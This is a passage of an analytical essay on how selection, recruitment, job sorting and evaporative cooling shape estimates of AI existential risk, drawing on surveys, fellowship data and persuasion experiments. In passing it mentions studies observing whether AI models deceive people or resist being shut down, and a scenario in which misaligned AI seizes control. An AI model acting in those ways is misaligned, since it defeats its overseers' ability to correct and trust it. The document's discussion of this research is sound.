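The link between knowledge and worry doesn't always hold either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that how much attendees had already heard about the arguments did not predict their estimates before the event. This may be because the talk was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and someone who knows little about AI risk but attends such a talk is probably more worried than most newcomers.

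### Replies on behalf of the believers

The filter works the same way whether a claim is true or false, so we can't conclude from it, or from other kinds of selection, that the believers are wrong. Whether the 672 people who left or the 328 who stayed made mistakes depends on whether all five steps are sound.

Expertise in any hard subject also requires persistence. The people who understand general relativity are the ones who didn't give up on it, and nobody discounts their opinion for that reason. But I think the comparison with AI safety only partly holds.

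Astronomers could check relativity against the orbit of Mercury, and a physicist who disliked the theory would have got the same answer. Researchers can now test some steps in the case for AI risk in a similar way, by observing whether models deceive people or resist being shut down. No such test yet exists for the step from that behaviour to a permanent loss of human control, so agreement among the people who stayed in the debate is weaker evidence for that step.

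Sceptics may also have stopped following the argument because of a poor objection. In Trammell's model a listener's error is random, so when the arguments are strong, the people who leave are mostly those who underrated them. For instance, 35% of Field's respondents agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. A common reply is that a capable system might hide its bad behaviour until no one could turn it off. Some of the 35% may have a good answer to that, and others may never have heard it. The number of sceptics is therefore no better as evidence than the number of believers, unless someone finds out where the sceptics stopped and why.

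### Making people hear the whole case

Random assignment would remove the filter. Researchers would recruit people without mentioning AI risk, pay them enough to finish, and choose at random who hears the entire case, including the best objections and replies, and who hears about something else. They would compare the two groups' p(doom)s, counting everyone they had assigned, because leaving out people who stopped listening would bring the filter back.

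If 80% of volunteers who finish the case believe it but only 33% of the assigned group do, filtering explains most of the agreement among the informed. If the assigned group also ends up near 80%, learning explains it. The result could even say a little about whether the case is sound. Suppose people accept each step of a sound case 85% of the time and each step of an unsound one 75% of the time. Among volunteers who hear all five steps, belief would be 85% or 75%, which is hard to tell apart. In a compulsory hearing it would be 44% or 24%. (Nobody knows the real acceptance rates, so this would be suggestive at best.)

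No experiment has combined random assignment with a full hearing of the arguments about AI risk. Months-long debates between sceptics and people concerned about the risk come closest to a full hearing, but their organisers chose participants partly for the views they already held. The experiments that use random assignment have relied on much shorter material.

As an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage by Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a vivid account of AI in the near future, or a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large change.

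In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer readings and paid participants in the United States $16.50 each. They randomly assigned each person one of five packets of articles. Four packets explained AI neutrally, and the fifth, called "Doomsday", covered catastrophic risks. After reading, the 97 Doomsday participants included in the analysis had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to p(doom), whether humans might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group's answers only with the same people's earlier answers, so some of the change could have come from answering a second set of questions.

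In its polls for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked about 570 members of the American public for their p(doom) before and after each saw one of eleven arguments. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rise was about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was among the worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling, so it is doubtful that the ratings measured the quality of the arguments.

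In an earlier round, where counterarguments appeared under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the effect of hearing both sides in full would depend heavily on who wrote the objections and whether the believers had the final reply.

In about an hour at the Harvard event, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk and answered questions from a moderator who argued the other side. The median estimate among 89 attendees rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose by 6 points. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. The newcomers seem to have learned from the arguments, but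 there was no control group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard.

Filtering may have affected even this result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* excludes from its comparison another 40 people who answered the survey before the event but not after it. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who answered at the start was about 4 points.

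## Recruitment and hiring as filters on new entrants

People who accept the case for AI risk still have to find a place in the field. They decide which courses, fellowships and jobs to apply for, and the people who run these decide whom to admit or hire. Either decision can depend on what an applicant believes about AI.

### Schneider's model and its tests

In 1987 the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that the members of an organization grow more alike through three processes. People apply to organizations that suit them (attraction), organizations hire the applicants who fit (selection), and employees leave if they turn out not to fit (attrition). *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes Schneider's claim that people's attributes "are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". Schneider expected the sameness to do harm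 because like-minded staff would become ingrown and slow to adapt.

Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, tested the model on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations. The managers had taken the Myers-Briggs test, which places people on four scales, such as introversion to extraversion. The organization a manager worked for accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality* repeated the exercise with 2,745 managers across Europe and found a much smaller effect, between 0.3% and 4.1% depending on the scale. The two studies used different statistical methods, which may explain part of the gap.

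The evidence for attraction is weak. In *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988), 211 students watched recruiters describe two invented companies, one that rewarded individual performance and one that shared its rewards, and then accepted a job at one of them. The researchers had measured 14 of the students' psychological needs, such as the needs for order and for company. The two groups differed only in their need for achievement, and that difference (56.1 against 53.9) was small enough to be chance.

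Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, studied the values of 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. The applicants fitted their chosen company no better than other people looking for the same kind of work did. They had apparently chosen a type of work rather than an employer. If people choose AI safety in the same way, attraction would make the field differ from other fields more than it would make safety organizations differ from each other.

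Selection has better support. *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) measured personality in several waves and found that selection did most to make an organization's members alike. Billsberry's thesis, *The Role of Person-Organisation Fit in Attraction and Selection Decisions* (2003), found that applicants' similarity to the people they would work with was a better predictor of who got hired than their similarity to the organization. The results on attrition conflict. Billsberry's review of earlier work concluded that people who do not share an organization's values tend to leave, but *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between personality similarity and leaving.

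Most of these studies measured personality, which has little to do with a utility company's purpose. A person's p(doom) bears directly on whether an AI safety organization's work is worth doing, so the filter on it could be much stronger. Pooled studies of ordinary workplaces are consistent with this. Job satisfaction has a correlation of 0.51 with how well employees' values fit the organization, but only 0.08 with how well their personalities fit.

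### From a first course to a job

Many people enter the field through an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which runs several, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and hundreds of them now work on making AI go well, according to its *Technical AI Safety*. Even if "hundreds" means 900, more than nine in ten of those trained are not doing this work. BlueDot Impact's *Am I the right fit for BlueDot's courses?* tells prospective students that the courses are for people who recognise the potential risks of emerging technologies and want to act on them. Some people who don't recognise the risks presumably read this and never apply.

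Each step into the field often requires an earlier one. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, wants applicants who are motivated to make a difference in AI safety and have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. Career advisers also steer people towards further steps. The best known, 80,000 Hours, offers free one-to-one calls and lists jobs that might reduce AI risk.

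Research programmes are harder to get into. SPAR, which matches applicants with mentors who supervise their research, accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. MATS, probably the best-known fellowship, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, as an organiser reported in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 (5.5%) got offers.

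Applying to MATS can involve reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on the process. Long applications select for motivation even when they test only skill, because someone who thinks AI is probably safe has less reason to spend 22 hours on a 5% chance of a place.

Chance also affects who gets in. SPAR at first rejected one applicant, yeedrag, from every project, then accepted yeedrag after two mentors asked what had happened. This kind of luck keeps out applicants whether or not they are worried about AI risk.

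The MATS fellowship reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models), also runs a fellowship. A former participant, vivekstills, advises applicants in *Programs Directory* that they need a real piece of technical work and a specific reason for being drawn to the research area. These criteria test skill and motivation, and an applicant with a p(doom) of 1% could meet both.

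### Belief filters and skill filters

A fellowship can have a low acceptance rate without filtering strongly on belief. Suppose half of its applicants have a p(doom) of 30% and half have one of 5%, for a mean of 17.5%. If the fellowship accepts the 5% who code best, and coding ability is unrelated to worry, the mean among those accepted is still 17.5%. If it still accepts 5% but worried applicants are four times as likely to get in, the mean rises to 25%.

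MATS has published data that help separate the two kinds of filter. It tells applicants it wants people who are "genuinely committed" to reducing AI risk and who already know the main models of that risk. On the summer 2026 application form, MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the lists of preferred candidates drawn up by the fellowship's research groups. Of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants, 3.8% appeared on at least one list, compared with 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. Combining the figures for all five score groups gives an average score of about 69 for applicants and 77 for people on the lists.

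Skill seems to have mattered more. If you pick one applicant who made it onto a list and one who didn't, the first has the higher risk-ranking score 65% of the time (chance would be 50%). For the composite score of research ability, technical ability and soft skills, the figure is 82%, as MATS (2026) reports in an overview of its selection process. This comparison favors skill, because MATS used the composite score to decide who reached the final stage. Among applicants who reached that stage, the figures were much closer, at 61% for the risk ranking and 68% for the composite.

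Most of the risk ranking's effect came before the research groups reviewed any applicants, since those who scored low on it were less likely to reach the final stage. This may be because the skill score also partly filters for belief. For applicants who wanted to do empirical research, MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. Research skills made up half of the composite, so someone who scored 80 on everything would get a composite of 80 with directly relevant experience and 64 with distant experience. People often have relevant experience because they were already worried about AI. References from AI safety organizations also predicted selection better than other references did, which favours people already known in the field.

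However, a risk ranking does not show an applicant's p(doom). One applicant can rank AI takeover first while thinking it has a 2% chance of happening, and another can look up what the field worries about most and give that answer. Application answers also cannot show how a programme affects people's beliefs. MATS could find out by asking all applicants, including those it rejects, for their p(doom) when they apply and again a year later.

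### An organiser who formed no view

Application data leave out everyone who never applied. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* is an account by a data scientist in Finland who had studied machine learning and volunteered as an organiser for the country's effective altruism group, which made her an ideal recruit on paper.

She first heard about AI risk at the group from two people with backgrounds in philosophy. One asked if she had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the danger, so she borrowed it from a library and soon gave up. She told the group that she would worry about people misusing AI instead, and later that she didn't know enough to have an opinion. As she grew more involved in effective altruism, she started telling herself that she wasn't talented enough to help. The career stories on the 80,000 Hours website seemed to be about exceptional people, and she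 took one of its podcast episodes to mean that AI safety work required a PhD from a particular group at a top university. (Another student in the group concluded from the same part of the episode that motivated people didn't need a PhD at all.)

Then she saw an advertisement for a machine learning bootcamp for people interested in AI safety. What it taught sounded a lot like her daily work, so she could no longer believe her skills were irrelevant. She read *Superintelligence* properly, read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and took an introductory course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. In 2022 she still had no coherent opinion.

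She noticed that she was afraid to conclude that AI risk didn't matter, so she didn't really want to make up her mind. She also noticed that the threats to humanity that seemed more likely to her than AI, such as engineered diseases, were the ones she knew least about. She wondered whether some biologists privately doubted the danger from disease and kept quiet, as she had come to do about AI.

Her case fits neither of the simple accounts of why people stay out, because she didn't reject a step in the argument and stop listening, and no employer turned her down. A survey of AI safety workers would miss her, and a survey of sceptics might too, because the doubts she voiced never became a settled view. If many technically trained people respond to the arguments as she did, the field loses them and the people in it don't find out why.

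### Hiring for the mission

One argument for hiring people who share the mission is that managers have to trust their researchers, because it is hard to tell whether a year of research has made AI any safer. Someone who cares about the answer needs less supervision than someone who only wants publications. Another argument is that a fellow who learns to train and test language models can use the same knowledge to make them more capable, at a company that may pay more. MATS's analysis cites a memo in which Chris Ackerman argues that the fellowship should screen more aggressively for commitment to AI safety.

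Committed people might also persist longer, though the evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed. In pooled studies, people's fit with their organization has a correlation of 0.51 with their self-reported commitment, but only −0.14 with leaving and 0.07 with job performance. These studies did not measure whether people would use their skills against the organization's purpose, which may be what an AI safety employer fears most.

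Critics inside effective altruism have argued that "value-aligned", the movement's usual term for people who share its mission, in practice means accepting a whole set of views, including utilitarian ethics and a particular way of estimating existential risk. They say employers and funders often prefer inexperienced people who accept these views to outside experts who do not, and that people with objections learn to present them as naive questions. Most of these critics work on existential risk themselves, and they stayed anonymous because they feared losing funding. Their fear is some evidence for their complaint, though they may be wrong about what would happen if they spoke up.

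Prominent funders have replied that they value pluralism and that applicants should feel free to disagree with them. The critics doubt that this helps much when most of the money comes from a few closely connected sources. MATS uses a measure of research diversity when it chooses mentors. That should produce a wider range of projects, but people working on very different projects can still have the same p(doom).

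Screening for belief also rewards people who learn the expected answers. In the pooled workplace studies, direct ratings of how well an applicant fitted an organization had a correlation of 0.50 with job offers. When researchers worked out the fit from separate descriptions of the applicant and the organization, the correlation was 0.03. Employers seem to hire people who come across as a good fit, but may be poor at judging actual fit.

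Some of the disagreement would disappear if employers separated caring about a risk from thinking it likely. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably spend a career trying to reduce it, since 2% of eight billion people is 160 million. An employer who asks applicants how likely catastrophe is, and prefers high answers, may lose a colleague who would have noticed that a danger was exaggerated. Asking whether they would stay if the work became dull would select for some of the persistence employers want without excluding people with low estimates.

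### Whether higher pay weakens the filter

Frontier labs can offer safety researchers interesting technical problems and high salaries, which are reasons to join that don't depend on p(doom). In the threshold model, if good pay lowers the minimum p(doom) at which people join from 10% to 1%, the joiners' median falls from 19% to 6%.

Good pay also brings in more applicants, so a lab can be choosier. This weakens the filter on beliefs if the lab picks the best engineers, but could make it stronger than before if the lab has fifty good engineers for each post and picks those who seem most worried about AI risk. High salaries also give unworried applicants more reason to sound worried, so the lab's staff could seem to agree about risk more in interviews than they do in private.

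The route into a lab probably matters as well. MATS matches fellows with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so researchers who reach a lab that way have already passed a screen for commitment. An engineer who answers an ordinary job advertisement and later moves to a safety team may never have faced one. A lab could compare the two groups' beliefs about risk by asking recruits for an anonymous p(doom) on their first day, before colleagues influence them.

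## How optimists and pessimists spread across organizations

Many people in the AI safety field prefer an employer that shares their view of AI risk, and they can change jobs to find one. This sorting makes organizations differ more from one another, even if the field's overall mix of beliefs stays the same.

### Two employers exchange staff

Suppose two employers each have five staff, with p(doom)s of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, for a mean of 30%. Then the first employer starts selling AI products, and its most worried employee, at 75%, leaves for the second. The second employer's least worried employee, at 5%, moves to the first. This exchange lowers the first employer's mean to 16% and raises the second's to 44%. If the first employer's person at 40% then swaps places with the second's person at 10%, the means become 10% and 50%.

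All ten people still hold their original estimates, and their overall mean is still 30%. But their employer now accounts for 62% of the variation in their estimates, up from none. Someone who surveyed only the first employer, before and after, would think its staff had become much less worried.

People also choose where to work based on what they think will reduce the risk. Two researchers may both put the risk at 40%, but one joins a frontier lab because she thinks a careful company might set a good example, while the other refuses because he thinks any such company speeds up the race. The staff of two organizations can therefore have the same average p(doom) and disagree about what to do.

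Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and some also mentioned personal conflicts. Most of Anthropic's early staff then came from the AI safety community.

### Bensinger's survey of 2021

The best evidence on how risk estimates differ between employers is more than five years old. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) invited about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk to answer two questions. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and representatives passed the survey on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy,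 a major funder of the field. Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those invited.

Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be worth "drastically less" than it might have been. The first attributed this loss to humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the second to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

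Answers to the second question varied a lot by employer:

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| No employer given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |

The mean risk estimate among the five respondents from MIRI was almost three times the mean among the 22 from other named employers. Because the MIRI group was so small, leaving it out lowers the overall mean only from 40% to 35%. The 17 respondents who named no employer may have included more MIRI staff, which would make the true gap hard to calculate. Nobody gave DeepMind as their employer.

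People at the same organization also disagreed. At FHI, four people answered about 10% to the second question, while one technical researcher answered 40%. Across the whole survey, one person answered 2% and another 96%.

In 2017, Bensinger worked with a researcher outside MIRI on a prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in the first question. Only 11 (58%) of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organizations did so. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the original claim should have been more cautious. Sorting could produce such a mistake, because someone with worried colleagues may overestimate how worried everyone else is.

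### What critics said about the survey

The wording drew several complaints. "Drastically less" could mean losing anywhere from a tenth of the future's value to nearly all of it. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth, but a commenter pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe requires the loss of most of humanity's potential. One respondent's answer was a compromise between two interpretations, a future that is good but could have been far better and one in which humanity destroys the world. The answers are therefore not quite estimates of p(doom) as most people use the term.

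Another commenter compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates, many from people at the same organizations, and found that Bensinger's were roughly the fourth highest. Bensinger had warned that respondents might have been influenced by knowing that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, or by an online argument that prompted the survey.

Someone who had helped run another survey of the field at about that time reported a mean of 23% and a median of 10% from 75 people. That survey also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised its figures. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. But MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's respondents can't explain the whole difference, because people at the other named employers in his survey still had a median of 26%.

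Bensinger replied that the other survey's format might have encouraged low answers. It offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, and respondents had to scroll a long way to reach the high ones. Another commenter suggested asking people for both their own impression and their estimate after considering other people's opinions, and predicted that the second set of answers would vary less. If so, some of the gap between MIRI and the rest would reflect how much weight people give to outsiders' opinions.

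### Disagreement since 2021

Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown by employer since. The nearest substitute covering views inside the field is a set of 17 interviews that FAR AI, a safety research organization, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. *Big Picture AI Safety*, the resulting report, describes more opposition to the field's standard views than its author had expected.

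Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight may not have taken a side, because the interviews did not cover every topic. Some worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or people gradually losing influence. Four expected a very fast jump in AI abilities once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Those who expected a fast jump disagreed about its speed. David Krueger, an AI researcher, found it highly plausible that the change would take less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra, who has written widely on AI forecasting, expected it to take between several months and a couple of years.

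The interviewees also disagreed about which organizations deserved support. The mistakes they attributed to the AI safety movement included helping the leading AI companies, and so feeding a race between them, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. These disagreements would push people towards different employers even if they had the same p(doom).

The sample probably understates the range of views at both ends. The interviewer approached MIRI staff, but none was available, and everyone interviewed already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

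### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of Anthropic's staff and American adults to many of the same questions. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

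*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes an internal poll of 1,334 Anthropic staff from all departments and a survey by the polling company Morning Consult of 10,980 adults who had signed up to an online panel, both conducted in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for Anthropic staff.

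These questions measure expected capability and economic effects rather than p(doom). The question closest to risk was about unemployment. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was very similar in both groups. But expecting unemployment is only weak evidence of what someone believes about extinction. Unemployment is a common worry. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI-induced job loss.

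Faster expected progress can still raise a person's p(doom). Suppose two people agree that superhuman AI, if anyone builds it, has a 10% chance of causing extinction. One thinks there is a 90% chance that someone will build it this century, and the other thinks 40%. Their p(doom)s for this century are then 9% and 4%.

### The main camps

MIRI's leaders are still the best-known pessimists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't think a more careful company would change that. MIRI now focuses on campaigning for a halt rather than on technical research.

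Not everyone who advocates a pause in AI development is nearly certain of disaster. In November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could easily support such a ban, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is enough to justify a long delay.

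Safety staff at frontier labs generally work on the assumption that research and careful engineering can make the risk manageable. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals. People can work this way and still have a high p(doom), and the company's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

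People who follow the company closely disagree about whether this approach is enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that the outlook is grim if they are much harder. In a long criticism, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) concedes that the strategy might be the best available if the risk from misaligned AI is negligible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

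Academic machine learning researchers have no common position or spokesperson, so surveys are the best guide to their views. The median p(doom) in the 2023 author survey was 5%, and Field's mostly academic respondents were split between seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

The founders of Mechanize are much more favourable to rapid automation. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil previously worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In 2025 they started Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues that full automation is inevitable and that people can choose only whether to hasten it. Another Mechanize essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for making a case that present evidence cannot refute. A safety researcher who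 joins a company like Mechanize leaves the field and so changes its average view of risk, unlike one who moves between two safety employers.

### Sorting, the job or the evidence?

Sorting is the most natural explanation for the views of people who start an organization because they disagree with their old one. Anthropic's founders were dissatisfied with OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so working at Anthropic can't have caused their dissatisfaction. The explanation is harder to determine for MIRI's staff, who may have joined because they were already very worried or become more worried after years among very worried colleagues. A survey at one date cannot separate the two effects.

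The job itself could explain much of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, because people who see AI speed up their work every day have good reason to expect further gains. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. It also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less.

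But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and staff who own shares have a financial reason to believe in it. The gap is also not unique to Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes wide differences between AI experts in general and the public over AI's effects on jobs, the economy and healthcare. Sorting between AI companies can't explain a difference found across the whole profession, though selection into the profession might.

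Access to different research evidence explains the 2021 results less well. OpenAI's staff worked more closely with the largest language models than MIRI's did, yet their mean estimate was about a quarter of MIRI's. Private knowledge of those models could explain the gap only if it was reassuring. MIRI's researchers, however, had done years of theoretical work, which they may have taken as evidence that the problem was very hard. The Mechanize founders' views also don't fit a simple explanation based on evidence, since at Epoch AI they had studied the rapid growth in AI that worries many safety researchers.

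Sorting by belief probably weakens when a company grows rich. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that researchers now change labs for money, computing power and influence as well as ideology. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about recruits who come for the money and not the mission. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. If the first 300 had an average p(doom) of 30% and the next 4,700 averaged 10% (both figures are invented), the company's average would have fallen to about 11% without any of the early staff becoming less worried.

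## The evaporative cooling model and its assumptions

Departures can concentrate a group's beliefs, and Yudkowsky's *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) argued that this happens after a crisis. Rapid hiring can dilute a group's beliefs.

Yudkowsky started from the observation that some cults grow more fervent after an event that ought to discredit them, such as a flying saucer failing to arrive on the promised night. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief clashes with their actions or with something else they know. Someone who has given away their property because the saucers are coming can't bear to admit the mistake, so they find reasons to believe even more strongly. Yudkowsky's alternative was that a group can become more fanatical because its least fanatical members leave, even if the beliefs of those who stay don't change.

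### From atoms to believers

Physicists use evaporative cooling to bring trapped atoms to very low temperatures. The trap is an energy barrier a little higher than the atoms' average energy. The atoms collide and exchange energy, so occasionally one gains enough to escape. It takes an unusually large amount of energy with it, so the average energy of the remaining atoms falls even though none of them slowed down when it left. Later collisions give other atoms enough energy to escape too.

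In the analogy, the hot atoms are the sceptics, and the group "cools" as it becomes more fanatical. After a shock, the more sceptical members, who had been restraining the others, leave first. The remaining discussions are between extreme fanatics and slightly less extreme ones, so the middle of the group shifts towards fanaticism. Former moderates are now outliers and may leave next.

Suppose seven colleagues have p(doom)s of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on up to 70%, for a mean of 40%. Each will tolerate a group mean up to 35 points above their own estimate, so nobody leaves. Then a scandal lowers everyone's tolerance, and people now leave if the mean is 25 or more points above their own estimate. The person at 10% leaves, which raises the mean to 45%. The person at 20% is now 25 points below the mean and leaves too, though they would have stayed if their colleague had. The mean rises to 50%, and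 the departures stop because the least worried person remaining is only 20 points below it.

The mean rises because only people below it leave. If people equally far above it also left, the colleagues at 10% and 70% would leave together, the mean would stay at 40%, and no one else would leave.

Yudkowsky concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. A well-spoken dissenter also makes milder disagreement look reasonable. He admitted that this theory of moderating online discussions may not have worked too well in practice. His essay also gives a reason to exclude some people, citing the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its members stop trying to be understood by outsiders. One commenter replied that excluding dissenters speeds a group up whether or not it is going in the right direction.

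### Fervour among those who stay

Yudkowsky's essay separately claims that after the moderates leave, the people who remain encourage one another and suppress dissent, so each may become more fanatical. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction because evaporative cooling has no equivalent process.

This claim has some support from research on group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after talking with one another. *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 2019) reports that hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found this tendency. Sunstein adds that departures can strengthen it, because if only the strongest loyalists stay, the typical member is more extreme, and discussion then pushes the group further. But the article cites no study of departures and discussion acting together.

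If the five remaining colleagues each raise their estimate by 5 points over the next year, their mean reaches 55%. In the Price equation, the retention term is +10 and the within-person term is +5.

Repeated surveys of the same people could help to distinguish Yudkowsky's explanation from cognitive dissonance. Dissonance should raise people's risk estimates soon after the shock, even in teams that nobody has left. If the loss of moderates is responsible, the remaining members' estimates should rise later, and most in the teams that lost the most sceptics.

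### The evidence in the essay

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Objectivism, the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand. By his account, when Rand's followers learned of her long affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden, many followed him into a looser, "open" version of Objectivism. Those who stayed were the firmest believers, and perhaps some undecided people who now heard only one side. Yudkowsky suggests this may be why the Ayn Rand Institute is "(reportedly) more fanatical" than the original circle.

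The essay gives no source for any of this, and the dates don't fit well. Rand broke with Branden in 1968, but the institute opened in 1985, after her death. The philosopher David Kelley, not Branden, led the split over an "open system" around 1990. Recruitment over those years could explain the institute's character just as well as the 1968 departures.

Yudkowsky saw the other example firsthand. On a mailing list about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits, a small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, most of the others stopped posting, and the remaining group moved substantially to the left. Yudkowsky doesn't name the list or give numbers, so his account is hard to check.

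The example also supports only part of the model. No event had cast doubt on transhumanism, and the libertarians who left may have believed in it as firmly as the people who stayed. A survey of the list could still have reached members who had only stopped posting.

### Hardin's earlier version

Yudkowsky could not recall seeing the analogy elsewhere but acknowledged that someone might have noticed it before. The underlying idea goes back at least to *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002), in which the political theorist Russell Hardin argued that fanatics may be responding sensibly to the little they know, most of which they learn from one another.

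*A fanatic is a person who cannot change their mind*, a blog post summarising Hardin's argument, describes how a fanatical group forms. People who always lose in ordinary politics may withdraw and join others like themselves. Over time the less committed members tend to leave, and the group identifies more intensely with its beliefs. If it also becomes isolated, its members may start to suspect the worst of outsiders.

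Hardin's version of the model does not require a crisis. *Conspiracy Theories* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2009) cites Hardin on how people select themselves into and out of extreme groups, but it describes a different order of events from Yudkowsky's, in which discussion first shifts the group's typical view and then the doubters leave. If AI safety loses its sceptics gradually in this way, its average p(doom) could rise without a scandal or failed prediction.

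### What would refute the model

Evaporative cooling requires the people who leave to have a lower average p(doom) than the people who stay. Researchers could test this by comparing the estimates that both groups gave before the shock. Enough people must also leave. If 1% of a group leaves, their departure can raise its mean p(doom) by only about one percentage point, so it could not explain a rise of ten.

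Newcomers can also undo the effect. Suppose a field has 1,000 people with a mean risk estimate of 30%, and 50 of them, with a mean of 5%, leave after a shock. The field's mean rises to 31.3%. If 300 people with a mean of 20% then join, it falls to 28.6%, below the original 30%. In a fast-growing field, a survey that found many newcomers with low estimates would therefore count against the model, even if every leaver had been a sceptic.

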